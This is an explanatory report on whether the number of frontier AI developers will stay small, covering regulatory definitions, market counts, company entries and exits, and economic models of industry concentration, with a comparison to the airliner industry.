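# Will the number of frontier AI developers stay small, and which governance proposals assume that it will?

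## What a frontier developer is, and which companies have joined or left

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business), Meta, Amazon and a group of Chinese companies that includes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba trail them by a distance that depends on the measure.

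Much AI safety policy assumes that there will be few frontier developers. If there are five, a government could plausibly test every powerful model before its release, and the companies could plausibly agree to slow down together. Both are less plausible with 50 or 100 companies. Economists, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the number will stay small, partly because they have different views about costs and markets and partly because they count different things.

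### How companies make and sell a large model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which training adjusts. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, computers feed the model fragments of text ("tokens"), have it predict the next fragment, and adjust the parameters to improve its prediction. Later stages use examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that produced correct ones.

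Researchers call the computing work "compute" and measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Under a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, pretrained its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By that rule, the pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

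Running the finished model takes compute as well. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, treats training as a fixed cost, which the developer pays before selling anything, and running the model as a cost that grows with every prompt. Developers recover both costs by selling chatbot subscriptions and by charging other companies per million tokens to query the model from their own software through an API.

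Some developers also publish the weights. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert calls a model "open weights" if anyone may download and run it, and "open source" if its training data and code are also available. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon offers its newest model, Ergo, both through its own cloud service and as a download.

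Buyers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Firms such as Artificial Analysis combine several benchmarks into one index. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators favour defining frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute, because compute can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about frontier models without some way to tell which models qualify. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for developers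 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted the same two tests in March 2026.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the 10^26 compute threshold to a 2023 US executive order, issued when no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, is therefore a frontier developer by the strictest compute test in force.

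But the compute threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. They found about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26, and they forecast that both counts will rise steeply by 2028. A company that has crossed a threshold also still counts as having crossed it, even if it later stops building frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, lists Inflection-2 among the early models above 10^25 FLOP, but its maker stopped competing at the frontier in 2024.

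Conversely, a training-compute threshold can miss a capable model. By the calculation above, DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the compute set by the European threshold, yet Goldstein and Salib judge that it far outperformed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Better methods get more capability from each FLOP, and distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability without a large training run. Maldonado notes that New York's law at first covered distilled models and that the March amendments dropped them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that developers now gain capability by letting a model reason for longer while it runs, which a training threshold does not count.

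Firms that further train someone else's open model are also hard to classify. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adds 10^24 FLOP of its own reinforcement learning. The result is at about three times the European threshold if the original training counts, but only a tenth of it if just the start-up's work counts. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Kumar and Manning left such firms out of their forecast and warned that regulators might face more models than it showed. Of all the hard cases, this one could change the number of frontier developers the most, because thousands of others could modify each strong open model as soon as it is released.

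Kumar and Manning's alternative covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, so the threshold rises as the largest run grows. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP qualified in 2023, when the largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25, but stopped qualifying when Grok 3 passed 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That one model is enough to qualify Meta under the European rule, but under this test Meta has to keep training larger models to stay covered. DeepSeek's V3 falls outside this test too.

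The arithmetic behind the relative definition gives the maximum number of developers that can match a year's largest training run. If that run takes half of all the compute used for training that year, at most two developers can have made a run that size, and if it takes 5%, the maximum is 20. Kumar and Manning put the share at 46% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022, so the maximum was two developers in 2020 and six in 2022. These maximums rest on a database that omits many smaller models.

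Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead uses a ranking, defining a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. An earlier version of the definition used the top five. This works well for tracking how large the leading models are getting, but it can't show whether the leading group is growing, because the definition fixes the number of places.

One way to define a frontier developer is by its models' benchmark results. Rijo quotes a generous version from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Under it, a frontier model outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a developer less than a year behind the leaders qualifies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a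 score the leaders had reached about three months earlier, and Amazon's Ergo matched one from about six months earlier. By that measure, Moonshot and Amazon both qualify under the Forum's definition, but neither would if a frontier developer had to be level with the best.

Whether a model is "level with the best" also depends on the test. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came second. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, reported its score as 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. The results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo vary even more. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9) and Ergo (74.2) both beat Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (about 71 each). On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open,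 scored 56.6 on DeepSWE and 1.0 on Terminal-Bench Science. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has an interest in the results, but it is unlikely to have invented the Terminal-Bench Science result, because Ergo did poorly on it.

Public benchmarks also don't cover the models that companies keep private. Raschka allows that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back. A company that appears to be three months behind the leaders may therefore be further behind.

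The **economic frontier** is the best performance available at each price. A model is on it if no other model is as good for less money. Four OECD economists introduced this idea in a 2025 paper. Their summary in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) opens with DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the best models of January 2025 and cost users a tenth as much.

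Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5, according to Willison. The OECD weights input at three quarters and output at one quarter, so Kimi costs $4 per million tokens and Opus costs $8, before an adjustment for the hidden tokens that users of reasoning models pay for. On Willison's scores, Opus is on the frontier because no model scores higher, and Kimi is also on it because only Opus scores higher and it costs twice as much. A model that scores 53 is on the frontier only if it costs less than Kimi.

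The same logic counts a small, weak model as frontier if it is the cheapest of its quality. That suits buyers, who often want something cheap and adequate, but it is a poor guide to which companies might build something dangerous.

### Why the counts run from three to 47

The most recent systematic counts come from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of their models rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers on the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years. They include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Few stay on the frontier for more than a few months at a time.

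The figures come from a database described in the OECD's *AIKoD data*. Software collects the public price lists of 51 cloud providers, and researchers match each model to its benchmark scores. Two models are distinct if they differ in any of six characteristics, such as version, number of parameters or the length of text they can take in, so one product in two sizes counts twice. The count of 453 models therefore measures little beyond the number of variants listed. The count of 47 developers is more reliable, but it includes any developer with a language model on sale in the cloud. It can also rise when more cloud companies list more models, even if no new developer has appeared. The count can also miss developers, because the OECD's researchers have limited access to Chinese price lists and cannot see models that companies run only in-house.

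The OECD database separates the developer of a model from the provider that hosts it. This matters for Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models on a large scale. When Microsoft hosts a model from the French company Mistral, the database lists Mistral as the developer. Microsoft is also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum and a large investor in OpenAI, but only its own models could make it a frontier developer under any of the four definitions.

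In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib described the market as having "three, maybe three and a half" players. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the half is xAI. They count companies at the very edge, which in practice means those that have had a credible claim to the best model in the world. They class Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as fast followers, meaning companies that regularly offer what would have been the best model about six months earlier. Their argument that AI is not a natural monopoly depends on there being both a few firms in front and many close behind that keep prices down.

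| What the count covers | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at the leading edge | early 2026 | 3 or "3½" | Goldstein and Salib |
| Developers on the economic frontier | April 2026 | 8 | OECD |
| Developers with a public model at or above 10^25 FLOP | June 2025 | 12 | Rijo, from Epoch AI's data |
| Developers with a language model on cloud price lists | April 2026 | 47 | OECD |

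These numbers are consistent, and which one is useful depends on the policy. Someone worried about the first appearance of a new dangerous capability needs to watch three or four companies, but someone worried about it being available at all also needs to watch the followers, and perhaps the firms that modify their models.

### Who joined and who left

In 2017 Google looked like the natural monopolist. Goldstein and Salib recall that it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and the data centres. OpenAI and then Anthropic overtook it. By September 2023 OpenAI was alone in the lead with GPT-4. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) described the market at that point, but had to rewrite their paper a year later, when 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. The leaders had better models by then, so passing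 the original GPT-4 did not mean a company had caught up with them.

xAI is the clearest case of entry at the very top. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP 19 months later. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in a merger that Cross Entropy, an anonymous newsletter, put at $1.25 trillion. The newsletter counted xAI out all the same, on the grounds that the people who built the early models had left and that money could not replace what they knew. That is one unsigned opinion, though it fits with Goldstein and Salib's "half". SpaceXAI passes the compute test easily and its place on the capability test is doubtful, which suggests that a very large training run is not enough to keep a company in front.

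The Chinese companies arrived over about two years. Lambert's timeline of important open models lists DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and R1 in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April 2025, then Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu, another Beijing company, in July 2025. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

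*Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 a true frontier model and drew a contrast with DeepSeek's R1 that bears on whether Moonshot will stay at the frontier. DeepSeek did well in early 2025 by copying a new idea, the reasoning model, faster than most American companies did. Moonshot succeeded by doing the ordinary things well and at scale, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Moonshot's kind of success is easier to repeat, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within months. Alibaba is harder to classify. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* mentions that Alibaba announced another large model for open release, Qwen 3.8, in the same period, but Goldstein and Salib's label of fast follower still seems right.

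Income is the weak point of the Chinese group. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba, unlike Moonshot, can pay for models out of its other businesses.

New American laboratories have appeared too. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, and in 2026 it released an open model named Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters by Dubach's account. In Amazon's December results a successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 67.3 on DeepSWE, well ahead of Meta's open model. Forbes reported in October 2025 that a researcher from xAI was in talks to raise $1 billion for another laboratory, Humans&. It is unclear whether such companies are independent. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that fewer independent developers form because the quickest way to get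 capital and compute is through the same three or four providers, which already hold stakes in the leading laboratories.

Two start-ups left the field early. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection and most of its staff, and in June 2024 Amazon did much the same with Adept, which was building models to operate software. Neither start-up went bankrupt, but their independent efforts to build leading models ended.

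Amazon then built a research group, its AGI Lab, around the people from Adept. It closed the group in July 2026, according to Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that in the same month the company began to retire most of its Nova family, including the top model, Premier, and put what remained into a single new frontier model. Siegler observed in August that the chief executives of Amazon and Microsoft had both said publicly that they were content for others to lead. He was sceptical of how much this meant, because both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, both still had teams trying to build frontier models, and it is easy for companies that are not in the lead to say they don't mind.

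On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, which by Raschka's measure is the best American open-weight model, so removing Amazon from the list of frontier developers in August would have been a mistake. The company had cut its other models to afford one good one, which looked like an exit. That a firm as rich as Amazon made this choice is some evidence that frontier models are expensive to develop.

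All of this happened in less than four years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is a short time to judge an industry by. Several new companies got close to the frontier in that time. But investment rose throughout, so we don't know how many developers would survive a shortage of money. There were few exits, and the two clear ones were both start-ups without a profitable parent, as xAI was until SpaceX absorbed it. Acquisitions like that could reduce the number of separate owners even while the number of good models grows.

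Most of the movement was among second-rank developers. Goldstein and Salib name only four companies with a credible claim to the best model at any point in the two or three years before they wrote: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The number of second-rank developers has grown since 2023, which is decent evidence that it can keep growing. Over the same period, the only example suggesting that the number of leaders will grow too is xAI, which has since slipped back.

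## What economic theory predicts about the number of firms

Economists explain the number of firms in a market mainly by comparing the cost of entry with how much buyers spend. For frontier AI, both are rising fast, so the theory gives no quick answer, but it does show which facts the answer depends on. It also shows that the two sides in the debate about AI monopoly expect rather similar numbers of leading firms.

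### Natural monopoly and contestability

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. With C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however two firms divide the output. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering every customer's prompts costs $5 billion, which are the rough figures that Goldstein and Salib use for OpenAI. One firm can do all of it for $6 billion. Two firms that each train a model and answer half the prompts spend $7 billion between them, so the condition holds.

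It would still hold if the market were a hundred times larger, because a second training run always adds $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib object that a high fixed cost is not enough. In their example, one factory makes all the world's ping-pong balls until demand outgrows it, and then a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The example fits data centres well but training less well, since a developer can copy a finished model into as many data centres as it likes without retraining it.

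Their better argument is that the condition identifies only the cheapest arrangement, and competition may produce a different one. In the example, the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost, and both firms can survive if customers pay enough to cover the $7 billion total. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, reserves the term "natural monopoly" for the stricter case in which a second entrant would lose money. AI could easily meet the cost condition without meeting this stricter definition.

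Even a lone firm may have to price as if it had rivals. The economists Baumol, Panzar and Willig argued in 1982 that this happens in a contestable market, one that outsiders can enter and leave at no cost. If the incumbent charges more than its costs, an outsider buys the equipment, undercuts the incumbent, then sells the equipment and leaves. To prevent this, the incumbent prices at average cost.

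Polo lists the conditions the argument requires: nobody needs a licence, the entrant has the same technology as the incumbent, customers switch freely, the entrant can win them before the incumbent changes its price, and the entrant gets its money back when it leaves. Suppose the necessary equipment costs $1 billion and lasts four years. If the entrant can resell it at its full remaining value, entering for one year costs $250 million, and the incumbent cannot earn more than that above its running costs without risking entry. If nobody else wants the equipment, entering for one year costs the whole $1 billion, and the incumbent can earn up to four times as much before anyone has a reason to enter.

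A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover when it leaves a market. A developer can resell its chips or rent them out, but it cannot recover what it spent training a model that has fallen behind. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, take xAI's rise into the top three within 17 months as a sign of how contestable the frontier is for anyone willing to spend enough. They use the word more loosely than economic theory does, because xAI showed only that a rich firm can enter, and contestability also requires that it could recover its money on leaving. Incumbent AI developers can also respond quickly to an entrant, since they can change their API prices in a day. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, reports Schwartz's objection that even a market with easy entry and exit may not be contestable if incumbents can change their prices fast enough.

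### Free entry with a fixed cost

In the standard model of entry, firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost F, and those that pay it then compete. Entry stops when one more firm would lose money.

Sheldon works through a version in which buyers spend a total of S on identical products and each firm chooses how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. If total output is X, the price p is S/X. A firm that produces more sells more, but it also lowers the price of everything it was already selling, and this hurts a large firm more than a small one. With N equal firms and a running cost of c per unit, profit is highest where p(1 − 1/N) = c. Each firm therefore keeps 1/N of its revenue after running costs. Its revenue is S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying F. Firms enter until S/N² = F, which gives

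N = √(S/F).

If buyers spend $100 billion a year and each firm has a fixed cost of $1 billion a year, there is room for 10 firms. Each sells $10 billion and keeps a tenth of it, which just covers the fixed cost. An eleventh firm would cut each firm's earnings to about $830 million, which would not. If the market quadruples to $400 billion, the number of firms only doubles, to 20, because margins shrink as more firms enter.

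The square-root relationship weakens one of Goldstein and Salib's arguments. They say that training costs are small relative to revenue, comparing perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025. But under that relationship, a $13 billion market with a $1 billion fixed cost can support only three firms. This number is only illustrative, because the whole market is larger than OpenAI's share and the real fixed cost, which includes research and failed experiments, is larger than the cost of one training run. Still, a fixed cost that is a small fraction of revenue can keep the number of firms below ten.

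The number also depends on how hard the firms compete on price. If they sell identical products and undercut each other until the price equals the running cost (Bertrand competition), none of them can recover F, and the market has room for only one firm. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that competition among the leading labs was close to this. Many observers reported that prices barely covered running costs, and the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second in users' comparisons. In this model, fiercer price competition means that fewer firms survive, so falling prices can be a warning of monopoly, although Goldstein and Salib treat them as evidence against it. Differences between products soften the effect. As Goldstein and Salib point out, one customer may pay for Claude to write code and for ChatGPT to solve maths problems.

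### When firms choose how much to spend

So far F has been a given, like the price of the smallest efficient factory, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton analysed this kind of spending in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He called it an endogenous sunk cost, meaning a sunk cost that firms raise themselves to outdo their rivals, for example by spending more on research or advertising. When the market grows, winning becomes more valuable, so firms spend more and the cost of competing rises too.

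A simple version of his model gives exact numbers. Let u be a product's quality, measured so that buyers will pay twice as much for twice the u. Achieving quality u costs u^β, so a higher β means that costs rise faster with quality. Firms enter, then choose their quality, then compete on quantity as before.

Suppose one firm offers k times the quality of its N − 1 rivals. Buyers look for the most quality per dollar, so the better firm can charge k times the price while its running costs stay the same. Solving the quantity competition as before, it earns

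S × [1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)k)]².

With k = 1 this is S/N², as it should be. Differentiating at k = 1 shows what a small improvement is worth: raising quality by 1% raises earnings by 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³. The same improvement raises the firm's costs by β% of F, because F = u^β. The firm keeps improving its product until the two are equal:

2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF.

Free entry still means that F = S/N². Putting that into the equation removes S altogether and leaves

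(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

| β | Cost of doubling quality | Number of firms, whatever the market size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.7 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11.9 |

With β = 4 and a market of $100 billion, each firm spends about $7 billion on quality. If the market grows to $400 billion, each firm spends about $29 billion and products become about 40% better, but the market still supports only three firms.

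Sutton's own version has one more ingredient. As Arvas (2014), in *İçsel Batık Maliyetler ve Piyasa Yapısı*, summarises it, every entrant pays a set-up cost σ and then whatever it chooses to spend on quality. If that spending is (a/γ)(u^γ − 1), where a sets the cost of the first improvement and γ plays the part of β, the same steps give

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2 − (γσ − a)N²/(2S).

This agrees with the equation that Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take from Sutton's book. The last term disappears as S grows, so the simple result is approximately right for large markets, and it is exact when σ = a/γ. In small markets, firms offer only the minimum quality, and the number of firms is √(S/σ). Above a critical market size, they start competing on quality. With Ford and Stern's illustrative figures, the market has room for about 3.2 firms at the critical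 size, and the number falls slowly towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Buyers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

The value of β for AI is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib note that capability follows a power law in training compute, so doubling a model's performance takes "several orders of magnitude" more compute. If doubling takes a thousand times the compute, and buyers would pay twice as much for twice the performance, β is about 10 and there is room for six leading firms. If it takes a hundred times the compute, there is room for five, and if it takes ten thousand times, there is room for eight. Weaker returns to compute mean a higher β and room for more firms, because outspending a rival achieves less. These figures are only illustrative. A small gain in reliability may be worth a great deal to a company that wants to automate a job, which would lower both β and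 the number of firms.

The number of firms also depends on buyers' willingness to switch. Polo presents a simpler model by Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and a firm's market share depends on its advertising raised to a power r, relative to the total for all firms. As the market grows, the number of firms approaches r/(r − 1), which is 2 for r = 2, 5 for r = 1.25 and 21 for r = 1.05. If r is 1 or less, the number grows without limit. The ceiling therefore depends on customers moving readily to whichever product gets the most investment. If most customers are content with a cheap, adequate model, there may be no effective ceiling.

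Polo also mentions a related result by Shaked and Sutton that the number of firms stays limited when improving quality raises fixed costs rather than running costs. AI fits this condition less well than it did in 2023, because a model that reasons for longer gets part of its quality from running costs. A rival with a weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it for longer.

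Sutton compared the theory with the histories of 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Fariñas (2009), in *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*, retells the case of American frozen food. Many firms entered the industry from the 1930s, and an advertising race then cut the profits of the middle-ranked ones until a small group with strong brands dominated. The formulas give the maximum number of firms that a market can hold, and mergers can reduce the actual number below that.

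### The case for concentration and the replies to it

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made a similar case and called for regulation now. The argument has four main premises: high fixed costs, data from users, scarce inputs and vertical integration (one company owning several stages of production).

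Narechania, whom Goldstein and Salib quote on the first premise, argues that training is expensive and answering queries is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as queries increase. The largest firm then has the lowest average cost. Korinek and Vipra add that spending on compute for leading models has grown about threefold a year, which reduces the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they do not predict whether it will grow faster than compute spending. Under the free-entry formula, if the cost of entry triples every year while the market only doubles, a market that can support ten firms now will support only five within three years.

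Goldstein and Salib reply that following the leader closely costs a fraction of what leading does. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they argue, railways would not have been much of a monopoly. Two years later, a rival could have built the same line for an eighth of the price.

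The railway analogy is imperfect because a two-year-old AI model has to compete with much better ones, while a two-year-old railway line still takes passengers where they want to go. In Sutton's model, a product that offers too little quality for its price sells nothing. Fast following seems likely to add followers without adding leaders, and it may even reduce the number of leaders. If a lead lasts six months, the leader has only six months of high prices in which to recover the cost of a very large training run, so fewer companies will think the attempt worthwhile.

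The premise about user data has held up least well. Narechania argued that the first product in a market collects data from its customers, improves, and so attracts more customers. By 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought that such data was not the main source of better models. They also cited work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour the firm that is behind, if extra data loses its value quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that reinforcement learning depends mainly on how many good problems and virtual environments a company's engineers can build. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, yet Anthropic's models still compete with OpenAI's. A defender of the premise can reply that environments also cost money, so fixed costs have replaced data as the barrier. Goldstein and Salib also allow that user data might matter again for work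 such as an electrician's, which a model may have to learn on real jobs.

Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, which has held up better. A lab with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, and the share has grown since. If this advantage grows faster than research gets harder, the leader's lead keeps widening until it has a monopoly. Fast following gives little protection in that case, because a follower that stayed six months behind would be further behind in capability every year. The argument from reinforcement learning doesn't rule this out either.

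Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make the fullest argument about scarce inputs in *Old Moats for New Models*. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long, but they expect a concentrated market because established firms control the complementary assets, the things a company needs besides the invention itself. They list six: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the data that users generate. Companies without these assets would end up building applications on the leaders' models, much as small developers sell through a phone maker's app store. They thought the best hope of avoiding this was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to hurt its rivals, and they had Meta in mind.

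Newcomers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done better than that, training their own large models and publishing the weights. Moonshot is only a partial counterexample, because Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, and both own assets of the kind that Azoulay and colleagues describe. Goldstein and Salib are not entirely consistent about scarcity. They doubt that a state-funded lab could reach the frontier, because the industry is already competing for engineers and chips, and they mention rumoured pay packages of $100 million. The same scarcity should then keep out most start-ups too.

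Sheldon observes that costly approval procedures for genetically modified crops add to sunk costs and so reduce the number of firms. Similarly, if legislators design safety rules for an industry with only a few AI developers, those rules could help keep the number small.

Goldstein and Salib leave out vertical integration and analyse only the market for models because, they argue, market power across several layers is hard to predict. They also note that Google's own chips have brought competition to Nvidia. A good objection is that a company that owns both an AI developer and the cloud or chips that other developers rent can charge those developers more or refuse to serve them. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. Korinek and Vipra grant that integration can lower prices, since an integrated firm pays no mark-up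 to a supplier. But in the free-entry model, the number of firms halves if suppliers make entry four times as expensive, however little the models cost to copy. The owners of chips and data centres could therefore determine how many developers there are even if AI models met none of the tests for a natural monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib's last argument is about whether a small number of leaders would be bad. Drawing on the economists Aghion and Howitt, they argue that innovation is fastest when firms face some competition but can still make a profit. Roughly four leaders with followers close behind them might be near the best arrangement. This is a reason to accept a small leading group, but not to expect a larger one. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek already expected intense competition behind the frontier. The two sides roughly agree on the number of leaders but disagree about how far followers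 restrain them and what governments should do.

### Predictions that the record can test

If technology alone sets the cost of entry and that cost stays constant, the number of leading firms should rise with the square root of the market's size. Under Sutton's model, the number should stay flat while each leading firm's spending rises in proportion to revenue. Since 2023 the market has become many times larger and the number of leading firms has stayed at three or four, which fits Sutton's model better. This is weak evidence, because training costs that rose for purely technical reasons would also have kept the number flat.

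Fast following implies that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling and that followers stay a short time behind. Cost records and benchmarks can test both predictions, but not whether customers accept the follower's model as a substitute. Prices are a better guide to that. Opus 5.5 sells for twice the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro with only a narrow benchmark lead, so at least some buyers seem to care a lot about having the best model. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop implies a growing gap in capability, which should also show up in benchmarks unless the leaders keep their best models private.

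The argument from complementary assets implies that start-ups will struggle to stay independent of the companies that own those assets. Inflection and Adept both fit this prediction. Inflection did not stay independent even though Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in it. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment costs played an important role in both deals.

Their prediction of a shake-out is harder to test. They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, whose founders accepted years of losses because each hoped their own platform would be the one to survive. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and one or a few platforms were left in each market. If they are right, we should expect many loss-making developers before the market concentrates, so the number of recent entrants cannot refute the prediction. If funding became scarce for a few years and most of those developers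 survived, that would be good evidence against it.

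## Entry barriers in aircraft, chip-making and cloud computing

A handful of firms hold most of the market in airliners, advanced chips and cloud computing. Like AI developers, these firms spend heavily before they earn anything. Newcomers have tried to enter all three industries, often with government backing, and their results differ widely. Two companies still build almost all large airliners after half a century of attempts to enter the market, while a former cryptocurrency miner became a significant cloud provider within about three years.

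### Airliners

In the 1970s four firms sold large Western jets: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and a new European consortium, Airbus. Lockheed stopped making them in 1984. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and since then Boeing and Airbus have had the market almost to themselves.

American and European regulators reviewing that merger had to assess whether other companies could enter the market. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* cites Boeing's estimate that a new wide-body jet cost more than $10 billion to develop, and also lists steep learning effects and strict safety rules as barriers to entry. Boeing had argued that companies in Russia, India and East Asia might enter. The Commission found that most of them were likely to make only small regional jets, and that some were Boeing subcontractors.

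McDonnell Douglas's decline fits Sutton's model, in which firms must keep spending more on quality to stay in the market. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had for decades invested much less than its competitors in new aircraft, factories and research. Its share of outstanding orders by value fell from about 19% in 1988 to 6% in 1996. Almost all of the forty airlines that spoke to the FTC's staff said the company no longer had any influence on competition. Yet until shortly before, buyers had still benefited from having a third firm, even a weak one. A study that Airbus submitted to the Commission compared 52 sales contests from 1994 to 1996 and found that Airbus gave discounts about 7% larger when McDonnell Douglas took part.

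Much of the barrier is experience. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured it using Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStars it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Economists describe such a fall with a learning curve:

L = A × E^(−θ)

Here L is the labour needed for one plane, A is a constant, E is the firm's experience and θ measures how fast the firm learns. In the traditional version, E is the number of planes built so far, so labour per plane can only fall. But Lockheed's labour per plane rose after the 112th plane and peaked again at the 181st, in March 1980, when output was high.

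Benkard tested several explanations, including a strike in 1977 and the effects of changing the production rate, and none of them worked well. The data fit far better once the model allowed experience to wear off:

E next month = 0.96 × E this month + planes built this month

At that rate, only 61% of a firm's experience remains after a year (0.96^12). Benkard argues that aircraft makers lose experience because most of it is held by their workers, who leave or lose their jobs when orders fall. Lockheed's union contract made this worse by giving senior staff a right to better posts that opened up, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

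Experience also transferred only partly between products. When Lockheed began building a shorter version of the L-1011 on the same production line in 1978, about 70% of its experience carried over. With Benkard's θ of 0.63, the first short plane needed 0.70^(−0.63) ≈ 1.25 times as much labour as another long one would have.

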